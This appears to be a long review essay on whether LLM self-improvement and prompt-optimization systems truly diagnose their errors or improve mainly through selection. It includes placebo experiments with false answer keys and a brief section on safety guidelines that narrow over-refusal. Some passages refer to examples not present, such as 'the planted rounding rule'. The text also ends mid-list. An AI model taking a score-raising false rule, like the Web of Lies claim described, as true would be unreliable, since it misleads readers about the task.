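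These small models saw a failed question and its answer, then edited a page of instructions. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent revise its own program. Over 80 rounds, the agent went from solving 20 percent of the real software problems in SWE-bench to solving 50 percent, which might suggest that it diagnosed its failures well.

In most rounds, the system chose one of the agent's failed tasks at random. The reasoning model o1 read the log of the failure, including the results of hidden tests, and proposed an improvement. The agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then implemented the proposal in its own code. The system tested the new version and added it to an archive if it could still edit code. When the system chose later agents to revise from this archive, it was more likely to choose those with high scores.

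Because the tasks were chosen at random, Rong He could measure directedness from the public logs. The logs cover the main system and two variants, each run on SWE-bench and on a second collection of coding problems. In 145 revisions, the new agent worked and retried the task that had prompted the change. It solved this target task in 12 cases, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The agents repaired 8.3 percent of targets and 11.6 percent of their other failures, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the main SWE-bench run, none of the 23 revisions repaired its target.

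Ordinary significance tests can mislead here because each revision affects which agents and failures come next. The main test therefore works like a series of fair bets. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each revision that it will repair its target:

new stake = old stake × (1 + λ(y − q))

Here y is 1 if the revision repaired the target and 0 if not, q is the share of all the agent's failures that the revision repaired, and λ is the size of the bet. If seeing the failure made no difference, the gambler's stake would have at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. The final stake, averaged over 20 bet sizes, was 0.15.

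The logs could still contain a small, undetected effect. Rong He estimates that an ordinary test on this many revisions would have had a 96 percent chance of detecting a 10-point advantage for the target, but only a 72 percent chance of detecting a 6-point advantage.

The diagnoses weren't necessarily wrong, either. o1 was instructed to propose improvements that weren't specific to the failed task, and the agent that wrote the code never saw the failure. Early in the main run, three different failures led to the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. Such a change could help with many tasks equally and so show no directedness. Some failures may also have had causes outside the agent's code, such as the limits of the underlying model, so diagnosing them correctly would not have led to a repair.

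Luck and selection could explain the rise from 20 to 50 percent even if the revisions didn't target the failures that prompted them. Out of 58 tasks, a typical revision in the main run fixed about seven that the previous version had failed and broke about six that it had solved. Some revisions did better by luck, and the system could build on those. Rong He simulated this process with revisions that had no effect on average but varied as much as the real ones. The best simulated agent reached a median of 51 percent.

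One of the variants, which always revised the latest working agent whatever its score, supports the same conclusion. Its best result in 80 rounds was 23.3 percent. The simulation took the size of its random changes from the same logs, so it shows only that selection could have produced the improvement without accurate diagnoses.

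## Prompt optimizers shown false errors

The Darwin Gödel Machine's logs suggest that a system can improve by keeping its lucky revisions, whether or not it diagnoses its failures correctly. A more direct test is to give the model that writes the revisions false information about the errors. If the improvement depends on correct diagnosis, it should shrink or disappear. Researchers have run this test on prompt optimizers, which are programs that automatically rewrite a prompt to raise a model's score.

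### How a reflective optimizer works

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe one of the best-known optimizers that use a reflector, a model that reads errors and revises the prompt. GEPA works in rounds:

1. The optimizer picks a prompt from a pool, which at first contains only the original.
2. It runs the prompt on a few training questions and records the answers, the scores and any feedback, such as error messages.
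3. The reflector reads these records, works out which parts of the prompt led to success or failure, and rewrites the prompt.
4. The optimizer tries the new prompt on the same few questions and discards it if the score hasn't risen.
5. If the score has risen, the optimizer tests the new prompt on a separate set of validation questions and adds it to the pool.
6. When the budget runs out, the optimizer returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

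Across six tasks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2 and Qwen3 8B's from 45.2 to 54.9.

Agrawal and colleagues credit the reflector with diagnosing problems, and some of its advice reads like a diagnosis. One prompt, for a system that searches for documents twice, includes a warning that the first search may find the population of a small parish when the question is about the wider region, and an instruction to search for the region next. But the tests in steps 4 to 6 depend only on scores, so a lucky guess would pass and a correct diagnosis that didn't help would fail.

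### GPT-4 and the flipped answers

*Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024; not the DoVer group) reports an early version of the placebo test. GPT-4 revised prompts for Llama 2 70B on four tasks: counting objects, following walking directions and two tests of language understanding. In each round, GPT-4 saw four wrong answers and, in the main method, had to give three reasons why the prompt could have led to them. For the placebo, the experimenters flipped Llama's answers, so GPT-4 had to explain mistakes Llama hadn't made.

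On three of the tasks, the prompts improved about as much with flipped answers as with real errors. On object counting, the prompts did slightly worse with flipped answers, though the best scores were close. Ma and colleagues judged this from the score curves, without a statistical test.

GPT-4 was then asked to group the reasons it had given for the counting task. In one of the largest groups, the reason was that the model might not be counting "a" or "an" as one.

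| Errors that GPT-4 read | Share of reasons about "a" or "an" |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, flipped answers | 12% |
| Llama 2 70B, real errors | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, real errors | 22.7% |

GPT-4 sometimes raised this concern even when the prompt already said to count "a" and "an" as one. From the second round on, more than half of its reasons repeated a concern it had already raised about the same prompt. Ma and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was guessing from what it already knew about the tasks. Guessing that a model might miss the "a" in "a drum" doesn't require seeing any of its wrong answers.

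The errors may still have had some influence, since the "a" or "an" reason was considerably more common with real errors than with flipped answers.

In one walking problem, GPT-4's revised prompt did not address Llama's error. The directions were to turn around, turn right, take 5 steps and take 2 steps. Llama worked out that the walker had gone seven steps, but concluded that the walk ended where it began, even though all seven steps were in the same direction. GPT-4 suggested that Llama had misunderstood the starting point, mishandled directions or misread phrases such as "turn around". Its new prompt defined "forward" as up, "backward" as down, and left and right as movement to either side. These definitions may suit problems in which the walker always faces forward, which GPT-4 had apparently also seen.

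The placebo test also limited how much false errors could hurt the results. The experimenters changed only Llama's answers, so GPT-4 still saw real questions with their correct answers. In both conditions, the optimizer kept the prompts that scored best on real data, so it could drop bad advice. The models also often ignored new instructions, which would shrink any difference between rules based on real errors and rules based on false ones. When Ma and colleagues inserted an instruction that was easy to check, such as to include the word "Alright", Llama followed it less than half the time in most rounds.

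They also found signs that some of the reflection was useful. Rewording a prompt that GPT-4 had already revised once or twice usually led to better scores than rewording the original prompt. The revisions must have added something helpful, though it could have been general knowledge about the task.

### Claude and the wrong answer key

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, ran a larger test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet both answered the questions and revised the prompt. The title refers to a popular analogy between written feedback and the gradients used in ordinary training, which are calculations of how to change a model's numbers to reduce its error. Optimizers built on this analogy ask a model how the answer should change, then how the prompt should change to produce that answer, and then have it rewrite the prompt.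 If the analogy held, using a wrong answer key should make the prompt worse.

| Dataset | Task | False entry in the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Very hard science questions with several options | The option after the correct one |
| Web of Lies | Work out who is telling the truth, or whether it is impossible to know | A random answer |
| Multistep Arithmetic | Calculate with invented operators | The correct number plus a random whole number from −10 to 10 |

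Melcer and colleagues paired Claude's real answers with a false answer key, the reverse of the 2024 design, so many of Claude's correct answers would have looked like errors. Each run used 30 training questions, three per round. In the main version, run 30 times per setting, each new prompt replaced the old one whatever its score, so prompts made worse by bad advice were not filtered out. In a validated version, run five times per setting, the optimizer wrote three new prompts per round and kept the best one only if it beat the current prompt on validation questions.

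The false key didn't significantly lower accuracy on held-out questions in any of 12 comparisons. These covered the three datasets, versions with and without validation, and prompts revised either through the three steps above or by a single request for a better prompt.

This is good evidence against a large effect, but weaker evidence against a moderate one. With 30 runs, each comparison had a 79 percent chance of detecting a large loss, which the paper defines as 0.8 standard deviations of the results across runs. With five runs the chance was 12 percent, so the validated results show very little. In the 30-run comparisons of the three-step method, the false key did slightly worse on all three datasets, but none of the differences was close to significant.

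Removing the answer key had a clearer effect. Accuracy fell significantly on Web of Lies in the unvalidated runs with both ways of revising, but not on the other two datasets. One possible reason a missing key did more harm than a false one is that Claude answered "unknown" too often on these puzzles. A random key would still mark most of those answers wrong, so the reflector would have a sign that something needs to change, which it lacks when there is no key.

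Seeing examples evidently helped the optimizer, even though it made no detectable difference whether the answer key was correct. Claude could improve the prompts for GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic without seeing any questions, but the optimizer that saw questions and answers did better on Multistep Arithmetic and Web of Lies.

Melcer and colleagues think the optimizer mostly learns the task's format and general habits, such as reasoning step by step, avoiding the answer "unknown" and keeping answers short enough to finish. A reflector can pick these up from almost any example, and it rarely learns anything from the content of a particular question. In line with this, the optimizer didn't learn to reproduce the false answers even after 100 rounds of training on them.

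Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, offer some support from records of real optimizers. They compared prompts before and after 2,095 revisions by the optimizer DSPy. On tasks that require a sequence of steps, results were 6.2 percentage points better for revisions that added advice about monitoring one's own reasoning than for other revisions, and 6.0 points worse for revisions that added redundant material. Of 60 associations, only these two remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and they don't show that the added text caused the differences.

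If optimizers mainly teach format and good habits, they should help less with models that already have both. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports that searching for better prompts gave no statistically significant gain in accuracy on frontier reasoning models.

### A false rule that raised accuracy

Melcer and colleagues traced one of their most successful Web of Lies prompts to a mistaken diagnosis. In that run, Claude also acted as a critic and graded answers without access to the answer key, which was used only to improve the critic's prompt.

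One puzzle asked whether Raymond, Murphy and Sima were telling the truth, but didn't give enough information to determine the answer for one of them. Claude answered "unknown" for all three. The critic wrote that all three were truthful and that careful analysis would prove it. The reflector wrote that Claude had given up too easily and that such puzzles are designed to have definite answers. Two rounds later, the prompt included the sentence "These puzzles are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers".

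That is false, since "unknown" is sometimes the correct answer in Web of Lies. But Claude is usually wrong when it answers "unknown", so discouraging that answer raised the score. Melcer and colleagues tested each of the prompt's eight sections by removing it and by using it alone, and the section containing this rule made a clear difference.

With the real answer key, the reflector had to allow for puzzles with no definite answer, and it typically wrote more accurate advice, such as to try several approaches before concluding "unknown". Claude often followed this advice only in part, gave up early and scored lower.

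The diagnosis was partly right, because Claude did give up too easily, but its claim about how the puzzles were made was false. The same section of the prompt also told Claude to assume that each undetermined person was lying, then that they were truthful, and to look for contradictions. That method is sound, and the experiment didn't test it separately from the false claim, so it may account for some of the improvement.

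### Selection in place of diagnosis

A defender of these optimizers can reply that they do improve prompts, and that testing removes the bad rules. GEPA's results show how much it matters which prompt is revised. Across four tasks, Qwen3 8B gained an average of 12.4 points when GEPA could revise any prompt that was among the best on at least one validation question, but only 6.1 points when GEPA always revised the prompt with the best average. The reflector worked the same way in both cases. *Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Shi, 2026) found that reflection used only 2 to 15 percent of GEPA's tokens, and testing used the rest.

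*Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) removed reflection altogether. A model saw a few randomly chosen training examples and wrote a prompt, without reading any errors or revising an earlier attempt. The program repeated this many times and kept the prompt with the best validation score. The table shows GPT-4.1 mini's percent accuracy on the test questions.

| Task | Original prompt | GEPA | Generate and select |
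|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 65.0 | 59.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 64.2 | 59.5 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 48.1 | 49.8 | 51.5 |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8 | 90.1 | 94.1 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 40.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 |
| Average | 50.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 |

The simpler method matched GEPA's average with 55 percent fewer runs of the system. However, each task has only one result, and the tie depends on HoVer, where Chen reports a much longer search because a short one had scored only 45.7. With that score, the simpler method's average would have been 59.6, still achieving most of GEPA's improvement. GEPA scored higher on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math. Reading the errors may help on those tasks, but GEPA also differs from the simpler method in other ways.

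The more prompts an optimizer tries, the more likely it is that the winner was just lucky on the validation questions. When Chen tripled the search on LiveBench-Math, validation accuracy rose but test accuracy fell. The winning IFBench prompt scored 96.7 percent in validation and 51.5 percent in the test, a gap of about 45 points. The reported budget implies about 20 prompts and 30 validation questions. With those numbers, luck would typically add less than 20 points, so the validation questions were probably also easier than the test questions.

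Melcer and colleagues found that selection helped by giving the optimizer more chances to find a good prompt. On Web of Lies with a critic, writing five new prompts per round and keeping the best was significantly better than always accepting the new prompt, but writing one and rejecting it if it scored worse was not. For that task at least, trying many prompts seems to have mattered more than filtering out bad rules.

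Building on the finding that written feedback doesn't behave like a gradient, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, treat prompt optimization as a search by trial and error. They use diagnosis to suggest changes and measurements to decide which ones to keep. On a mental-health chatbot, eight rounds of noisy user tests together produced a reliable increase in the share of users who returned the next day.

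### Which evidence helps the reflector

Real errors could still be more useful to an optimizer than no errors. In *What Should the Reflector See?*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) compared nine ways of running an optimizer, with Qwen3.5-9B as both the reflector and the model answering the questions. In most versions, the optimizer tried new prompts on three training questions and ran a full validation test only on the prompt that improved most. The table shows gains on the test questions in percentage points. The middle column is calculated from the paper's results.

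| What the reflector saw | LiveBench-Math | Average of the other four datasets | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only failures | 33.7 | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| A balance of failures and successes | 28.2 | 2.3 | 7.5 |
| A random mix | 13.3 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| No examples | 12.2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| No examples, and no three-question test | 6.8 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

Showing only failures gave the largest average gain, but nearly all of it came from LiveBench-Math. On the other datasets, a reflector that saw no examples did about as well if the program first tried its prompts on a few questions. Each version ran only once per dataset, and the same prompt's score could differ by about a point between evaluations, so the small differences mean little.

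Zhou and Cheng suggest that the failures on LiveBench-Math led to reusable ways of reasoning. Answers that hit the length limit also counted as failures, so advice that kept answers short could have contributed. The study did not show the optimizer false errors, which would have helped determine whether it learned from particular mistakes or learned what the task requires.

It did test whether a model's judgment could replace measurement in choosing prompts. When the reflector saw a random mix and Qwen chose the most promising new prompt by reading the candidates, the average gain fell from 3.6 to 2.2 points. On three of the five datasets, no new prompt ever replaced the original.

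Choosing the errors more carefully may help a little. *AdaGEPA* (2026) changed one of the examples that GEPA's reflector saw in each round. On one task, choosing that example deliberately led to a final score 1.1 points higher than choosing it at random, but only about 0.3 points higher than ordinary GEPA.

Seeing errors helps much more when they contain facts that the model can't guess. In one of Yang and Shi's tasks, GPT-4.1 mini had to send customer requests to six departments whose names weren't in the prompt. The optimizer scored 0 percent when the reflector saw no feedback. It scored 92.5 percent when the reflector saw four failures per round with the expected answers and could build on its best earlier prompt. When the model had to write replies that followed a company's unstated policies, the score rose from 5.6 to 98.1 percent. On a date-conversion task that the model already understood,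 it scored 100 percent without feedback.

Yang and Shi didn't use false errors, but a reflector that copied the wrong department names into the prompt would surely ruin the first task. So the finding that false errors do little harm applies only when the model already knows enough to do the task.

On a set of bank customers' questions with 12 labels that the prompt did not list, accuracy rose from 37.2 to 85.6 percent when Yang and Shi added one sentence telling the reflector to copy facts such as exact labels into the prompt. GEPA reached 66.4 percent. Missing labels did cause these errors, and supplying them fixed the errors, but the reflector only had to copy the labels from the expected answers. On another task, where the prompt already listed every label, adding the same sentence lowered accuracy from 65.3 to 59.2 percent.

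### Reading a successful rule as an explanation

A higher score on held-out questions doesn't show that the statements in a prompt are true. Someone who read the successful Web of Lies prompt to learn about the puzzles would conclude that they all have definite answers.

Such a mistake can matter when the questions change. Suppose that 10 puzzles in a set of 100 have no definite answer, and the model correctly answers "unknown" to those but also wrongly answers "unknown" to 30 others. A rule against "unknown" loses the 10, but if the model then solves half of the 30, it gains 15 and the score rises by 5. In another set, 30 puzzles have no definite answer and the model wrongly answers "unknown" to 20 others. The same rule now loses 30 and gains 10, so the score falls by 20. Advice to test both possibilities before answering "unknown" would be safer in both sets, because it discourages giving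 up but still allows "unknown" when a puzzle has no definite answer.

As with the planted rounding rule, the quality of a revision and the truth of the explanation behind it need separate tests.

Both tests would be easy to run on the Web of Lies rule. Counting the "unknown" entries in the answer key would show that the claim about the puzzles is false. Rerunning the prompt with that claim deleted and the advice on method kept would show whether the score depended on the claim.

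## Principles written by the model itself and by a teacher

Prompt optimizers can improve even with false errors because they try many prompts and keep the ones that score well. Other systems search much less, so their principles depend more on what the writer learned from the errors. Depending on the system, the writer is either the model that made the errors or a stronger model, and it may be given anything from a full correct solution to only a verdict that an answer was bad.

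### One model in both roles

Zhang, Madaan and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes*, had each model write principles from its own mistakes. Their method, LEAP, needs only the few worked examples that a prompt for such tasks usually contains:

1. The model attempts each example 15 times without seeing its solution, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
2. A program compares the final answers with the known ones and collects the wrong attempts.
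3. For each wrong attempt, the model reads its own reasoning next to the correct reasoning and answer. It explains what went wrong and writes a principle.
4. The model condenses these detailed principles into about five general ones.
5. The model answers the test questions with the worked examples and one of the two sets of principles in its prompt.

With three examples, the first four steps take about 34 calls to the model. The model gets no feedback on its answers to the test questions, so any improvement there must come from the principles. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the models, all now long out of date. DROP contains questions about a passage of text, often requiring counting or arithmetic, and MATH contains competition math problems.

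| Model and test | Examples only | Detailed principles | Condensed principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, DROP | 72.1 | 79.6 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 36.4 | 39.3 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4, MATH | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, DROP | 83.4 | 83.6 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, DROP | 63.2 | 63.4 | 63.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, HotpotQA | 29.1 | 32.6 | 30.4 |
| Claude 2, GSM8K | 84.3 | 82.7 | 83.8 |
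| Gemini Pro, HotpotQA | 28.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |

GPT-4's gain of 7.5 points on DROP is by far the largest, but GPT-4 Turbo didn't show a similar gain. It scored higher without any principles than GPT-4 did with them. Each model wrote its principles only once per test, so we don't know how much a second set would have changed the scores.

On harder reasoning tasks, at least one version of LEAP beat the plain examples in 37 of 42 combinations of task and model. Having two versions makes such a win more likely by chance, since two independent coin flips would produce at least one win about three-quarters of the time. Both versions won in 24 combinations, which is better evidence, although Zhang and colleagues had selected the tasks where the results differed most.

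### What the correct solution contributes

LEAP gives the model the most favorable conditions for self-diagnosis because it uses the known answer twice, first to find the wrong attempts and then, along with the correct reasoning, to help explain them. Zhang and colleagues accept that models can't correct their reasoning without outside information, and they credit LEAP's success to the information in its few examples.

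Even with this help, the principles were often vague. In one case, a model had to find the power to which 1/3 must be raised to give 9, and it answered 2 instead of −2. The principle it wrote was to calculate powers of the base accurately, followed by the definition of a logarithm, with no mention of the missing minus sign. On a test question about powers of √5, the model had previously worked out the exponent for 5 instead and answered 7/2. With the principle in its prompt, it correctly answered 7. The definition may well have helped, but it would be just as useful to a model that had never made the first mistake.

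When GPT-3.5 Turbo was first asked to count the musical instruments on a list, it included four stoves and two lamps. One of the principles it wrote for such tasks was that a response should be relevant, because irrelevant information can confuse the user. With its principles in the prompt, it counted only the eight instruments. The relevance principle reads like advice on style, but a model could also take it as a reason to leave out the stoves and lamps.

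Because the baseline had no principles, the results don't show whether the mistakes were needed. General advice written from the correct solutions might have worked as well, which is a serious possibility given how little false errors hurt the prompt optimizers. Zhang and colleagues also tried an earlier method that shows a model wrong solutions alongside right ones, without stating any principles. After they improved the program that extracts the final answers, this method did no better than ordinary examples. So wrong solutions weren't enough by themselves, but principles might still have helped without being drawn from mistakes.

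Gemini Pro's principles for HotpotQA apparently failed for a different reason. Zhang and colleagues judged them correct, but wordy, repetitive and too closely tied to the examples they were drawn from. That would be another case in which a model correctly diagnosed an error but the diagnosis was too narrow to help with others.

### Rules that Llama 2 couldn't use

LEAP did not help the open models in Zhang and colleagues' preliminary tests. They report that these models wrote useful principles but did not follow them. To check whether better principles would help, they had Llama 2 70B answer questions with either its own principles or GPT-4's.

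| Test and writer of the principles | Examples only | Detailed principles | Condensed principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4 | 52.5 | 49.8 | 51.0 |
| MATH, Llama 2 | 16.2 | 13.8 | 14.2 |
| MATH, GPT-4 | 16.2 | 12.9 | 13.8 |

All eight scores with principles are lower than the score without them. Having a stronger model write the principles evidently didn't solve this problem, since GPT-4's principles did better than Llama's in only one of the four comparisons.

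Llama's accuracy on MATH fell by more than chance would explain, so "did not follow" isn't quite the right description. If Llama had ignored the principles, its accuracy would have stayed about the same. The extra text probably distracted the model or led it to apply advice where it didn't belong. It's also unclear how good Llama's own principles were, since Zhang and colleagues judged them by reading them. Giving them to GPT-4 would have tested whether a more capable model could use them.

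### GPT-4 Turbo as the teacher

In *Retrieved In-Context Principles from Previous Mistakes*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had a stronger model diagnose the mistakes of two student models. The students, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen-Turbo, answered training questions and made over a thousand mistakes on each of three datasets. For each mistake, GPT-4 Turbo received the question, the student's reasoning and the correct answer, then named a general reason, such as "Overlooking Details", and wrote several pieces of advice.

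A program then grouped the mistakes by reason, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote principles for the whole task from samples of each group. For each new question, the program also looked up similar past mistakes and added some of the advice written about them. The student read both kinds of principle before answering, without further help from the teacher. The table gives average percent accuracy over seven tests of maths, common sense and logic.

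| How the student answers | Qwen-Turbo, alone | Qwen-Turbo, with principles | GPT-3.5 Turbo, alone | GPT-3.5 Turbo, with principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 44.2 | 45.8 | 46.0 | 48.9 |
| Step by step | 61.4 | 63.7 | 55.3 | 59.6 |
| Step by step, after worked examples | 63.1 | 65.0 | 61.1 | 63.6 |

Sun and colleagues attribute Qwen-Turbo's smaller gains to its weaker understanding of language, which would make the principles harder to grasp and apply. Llama 2's difficulties fit this explanation. But Qwen-Turbo made fewer errors than GPT-3.5 Turbo in most of these tests before it saw any principles, so it had fewer to correct, which accounts for part of the difference. When the models reasoned step by step without examples, the principles still removed a smaller share of Qwen-Turbo's errors, about 6 percent compared with 10 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The two models also received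 different principles, based on different mistakes, so their ability to use advice is only one possible explanation for the remaining difference.

Much of the teacher's advice wasn't specific to the student. Its maths principles for both models included understanding the context, checking units and double-checking the work. Removing the advice that the program chose for each question generally hurt accuracy more than removing the general principles did. When the program chose the advice at random, students sometimes did worse than with no principles, so a correct diagnosis of one mistake can do harm when applied to the wrong question.

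In one example, a pizza costs $15 and the customer wants to add a tip of one-fifth. GPT-3.5 Turbo calculated the $3 tip correctly but gave that as the total. The principles it then received included a warning to double-check arithmetic, although its arithmetic was correct, and a reminder to include every component of a total, which addressed the actual mistake. It then answered $18. A teacher that supplies many principles can help even if most of them don't address the cause of the error, as long as the student picks out the one that does.

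Sun and colleagues say the teacher must be much more advanced than the student, which they list as a limitation, but they did not test whether this is true. They varied the number of principles, how the program chose them and the number of stored mistakes, but always used GPT-4 Turbo as the teacher. They never had the students diagnose their own errors for comparison.

### Training on self-written principles

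A student that can't make good use of advice in its prompt might still learn from it in training. *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* takes this approach with a method called STaPLe, using three small models from Meta, IBM and Alibaba. Most of the training prompts, such as requests for advice or summaries, had no single correct answer. Each prompt came with a reference response, usually the preferred one of two existing responses.

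The model writes a response to a prompt. If the response shares enough wording with the reference, STaPLe doesn't revise it. Otherwise the model reads both responses and names a principle that would make its own more like the reference. It does this up to 16 times. For each principle, the model criticizes its response and rewrites it without seeing the reference, so that it can't copy. A program keeps the rewrite closest in wording to the reference, provided it is closer than the original. The model then trains on the original response, the principle and the rewrite, and the process repeats with new prompts.

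STaPLe counts a principle as good if the rewrite resembles the reference more, whether or not the principle identified what was wrong. The prompt includes no instruction to identify a cause. The most common principles in the final lists describe good writing in general: "Conciseness and Clarity" for Llama and "Clarity and Conciseness" for IBM's Granite.

The table shows how often, in percent, a judge model preferred the trained models' responses to those of a fixed competitor. The last two columns show results after four rounds of training. The models in the second-to-last column trained on the rewrites but not on the principles.

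| Model | Before training | Trained on references | Trained on rewrites | Trained on principles and rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.9 | 26.4 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 30.2 | 30.1 | 35.6 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.4 | 30.0 | 37.8 | 40.2 |

Small models can improve with principles they write themselves. When the models trained on the rewrites alone, they still achieved between two-thirds and three-quarters of the final gain, although principles had helped produce those rewrites too. Training on the principles as well made a larger difference early on, putting the models about three points ahead after the first round.

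The exact wording of each principle hardly mattered. In another version, a program sorted thousands of principles into a few dozen groups and replaced each principle with a typical member of its group. The three models then scored 34.9, 38.8 and 39.9, almost the same as before. If the benefit depended on a precise diagnosis of each response, this replacement should have lowered the scores more.

After training, the models could write a response, name a principle and revise without a reference. A judge preferred the revision to the first response in 73 to 82 percent of cases after the fourth round. But the judge was asked which response better reflected the principle the model had named, so a model could score well by following a principle that its first response didn't need.

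### Comparing right and wrong attempts

All three methods rely on a correct or preferred answer from outside. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a majority vote. In its system, DiagEvo, one model invents maths questions and another, the solver, answers each question 12 times to produce the vote. The system discards questions that are too easy or too hard, or where the second most common answer has nearly as many votes as the most common.

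The solver then practises on the remaining questions. When an attempt disagrees with the majority answer, a diagnosing model compares it with one that agrees and looks for the first step where their reasoning differs. It describes the cause in 10 to 20 words, leaving out the details of the question. The first model uses this description to invent new questions that test the same weakness. The solver never reads the description, so it doesn't need to be good at following written rules.

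In one case, two attempts at an equation with logarithms reached the same two candidate solutions, but only one attempt checked which were valid in the original equation. The diagnosis was a failure to check candidates against the original restrictions. An earlier version of the solver had made the same kind of mistake with √(x + 6) = x, accepting both 3 and −2. A later version substituted both into the equation and rejected −2. The solver's agreement with itself on questions about this weakness rose from 48 to 75 percent. This example resembles a test on sibling tasks, because the error recurred in a different type of equation and became less common after targeted practice. But the solver was also practising on many other questions, so the diagnosis may explain only part of the improvement.

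In DiagEvo, a separate Qwen3 model diagnoses the solver's attempts. Wei and colleagues tried three sizes of this model. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of the solver, Qwen3-8B-Base.

| Training | Five maths tests | Four general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 33.2 |
| Invented questions without diagnoses | 69.5 | 37.2 |
| Diagnoses by a 4-billion-parameter model | 72.3 | 38.8 |
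| Diagnoses by a 30-billion-parameter model | 72.9 | 39.2 |
| Diagnoses by a 235-billion-parameter model | 73.3 | 39.3 |

Adding the smallest diagnosing model raised maths accuracy by 2.8 points, and replacing it with one almost 60 times larger added only 1.0 more. The smallest was half the size of the solver, though unlike the solver it had been instruction-tuned. In this system at least, most of the benefit didn't require a much larger diagnosing model.

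Wei and colleagues didn't grade the diagnoses, so the scores don't show how many were right. Some must have been unreliable, because when people checked the answers to 200 invented questions in the fifth round, the majority answer was right only 75 percent of the time. If the majority is wrong, the attempt labelled as a failure may be the correct one, and the diagnosis may describe a weakness in reasoning that was sound. The diagnosing model's prompt includes a warning about this and an instruction only to explain the difference between the attempts. The experiment also didn't include false causes for comparison, so the gain could partly come from practising varied topics rather than the right ones.

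### Who diagnoses safety failures

Safety failures usually have no single correct answer to compare with. IterAlign had GPT-4 write the principles and did not have the student write its own. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a stronger model probably limits the student to about that model's level of safety. They suggest that subject experts could replace GPT-4.

GPT-4 didn't always produce a usable rule. One of the "constitutions" that Chen and colleagues print is a verdict that the response was acceptable ("The message is neutral as it is an internal thought"), followed by a general reminder to be unbiased. GPT-3.5 Turbo had marked the response as bad, so the two models' judgments apparently differed, but the system stored GPT-4's output as a principle anyway.

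*Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) has the student model diagnose its own errors instead. The model writes a safety guideline from examples of harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. After seeing its errors, it rewrites the whole guideline to clarify vague distinctions and narrow rules that make it refuse too much. The system keeps the version that scores best and trains the model to follow it without being shown it.

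The instructions for this guideline address the problem in the invented chemotherapy example. They tell the model to distinguish requests by intent, real target and whether someone could act on the answer, not by wording copied from the examples. Because this gives the model part of the diagnosis in advance, a model that writes "judge the intent, not the word" may not have discovered on its own that it was reacting to single words.

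### Three separate needs

A system that writes rules from errors may need a model capable of diagnosing the errors, a known correct answer and a student that can follow the rules. The systems above combine these differently.

| System | Who writes the principles or causes | What the writer can compare the error with | How the student learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | The student | Correct reasoning and answer | Reads the principles |
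| Sun and colleagues' | GPT-4 Turbo | Correct answer | Reads the principles |
| STaPLe | The student | Reference response | Trains on principles and rewrites |
| DiagEvo | A separate Qwen3 model | An attempt with the majority answer | Practises on targeted questions |
| IterAlign | GPT-4 | Nothing, only a verdict that the response is bad | Revises using the principles, then trains |

GPT-4 gained 7.5 points on DROP from its own principles, while GPT-3.5 Turbo gained at most 4.3 points on average from those of a stronger teacher. This doesn't show that self-diagnosis is better, because the tests, the students and the number of mistakes were all different. Even with GPT-4 as both student and teacher, the gain from the same detailed principles method ranged from 0.6 points on GSM8K to 7.5 on DROP.

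A model that diagnoses errors less accurately can still produce a larger gain in score. Suppose that two student models each get 40 of 100 questions wrong. A teacher correctly diagnoses 32 of the first student's errors, but the student applies only a quarter of the resulting rules, so it corrects 8 answers. The second student correctly diagnoses only 16 of its own errors but applies three-quarters of the rules, so it corrects 12. Anyone who saw only the scores would wrongly conclude that the second student had the better diagnoses.

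The effect of providing the correct answer is just as hard to isolate, because none of these papers tests the same student and teacher both with and without it. If a student explains its errors well when given the solution, a stronger teacher may have little to add. Without the solution, the teacher's greater knowledge could matter much more, because the teacher may be able to work out the answer itself.

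Even an experiment that changes only the diagnosing model needs a student that can use good advice. Llama 2 did worse with principles, whether they came from GPT-4 or from itself, so its scores can't show which model understood the errors better.

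## Changing who or what supplies the diagnosis

To test whether a student model needs a stronger teacher, researchers have to change only the model that explains the student's errors. They have done this in code repair, prompt optimization and reinforcement learning. The more capable model's explanations led to better results in code repair and prompt optimization, but in reinforcement learning, students did slightly better when they had diagnosed their own errors.

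### Who explains why a program failed

The earliest of these experiments comes from Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* They separated the explanation of a failure from the writing of the new program:

1. The student writes several programs for a problem.
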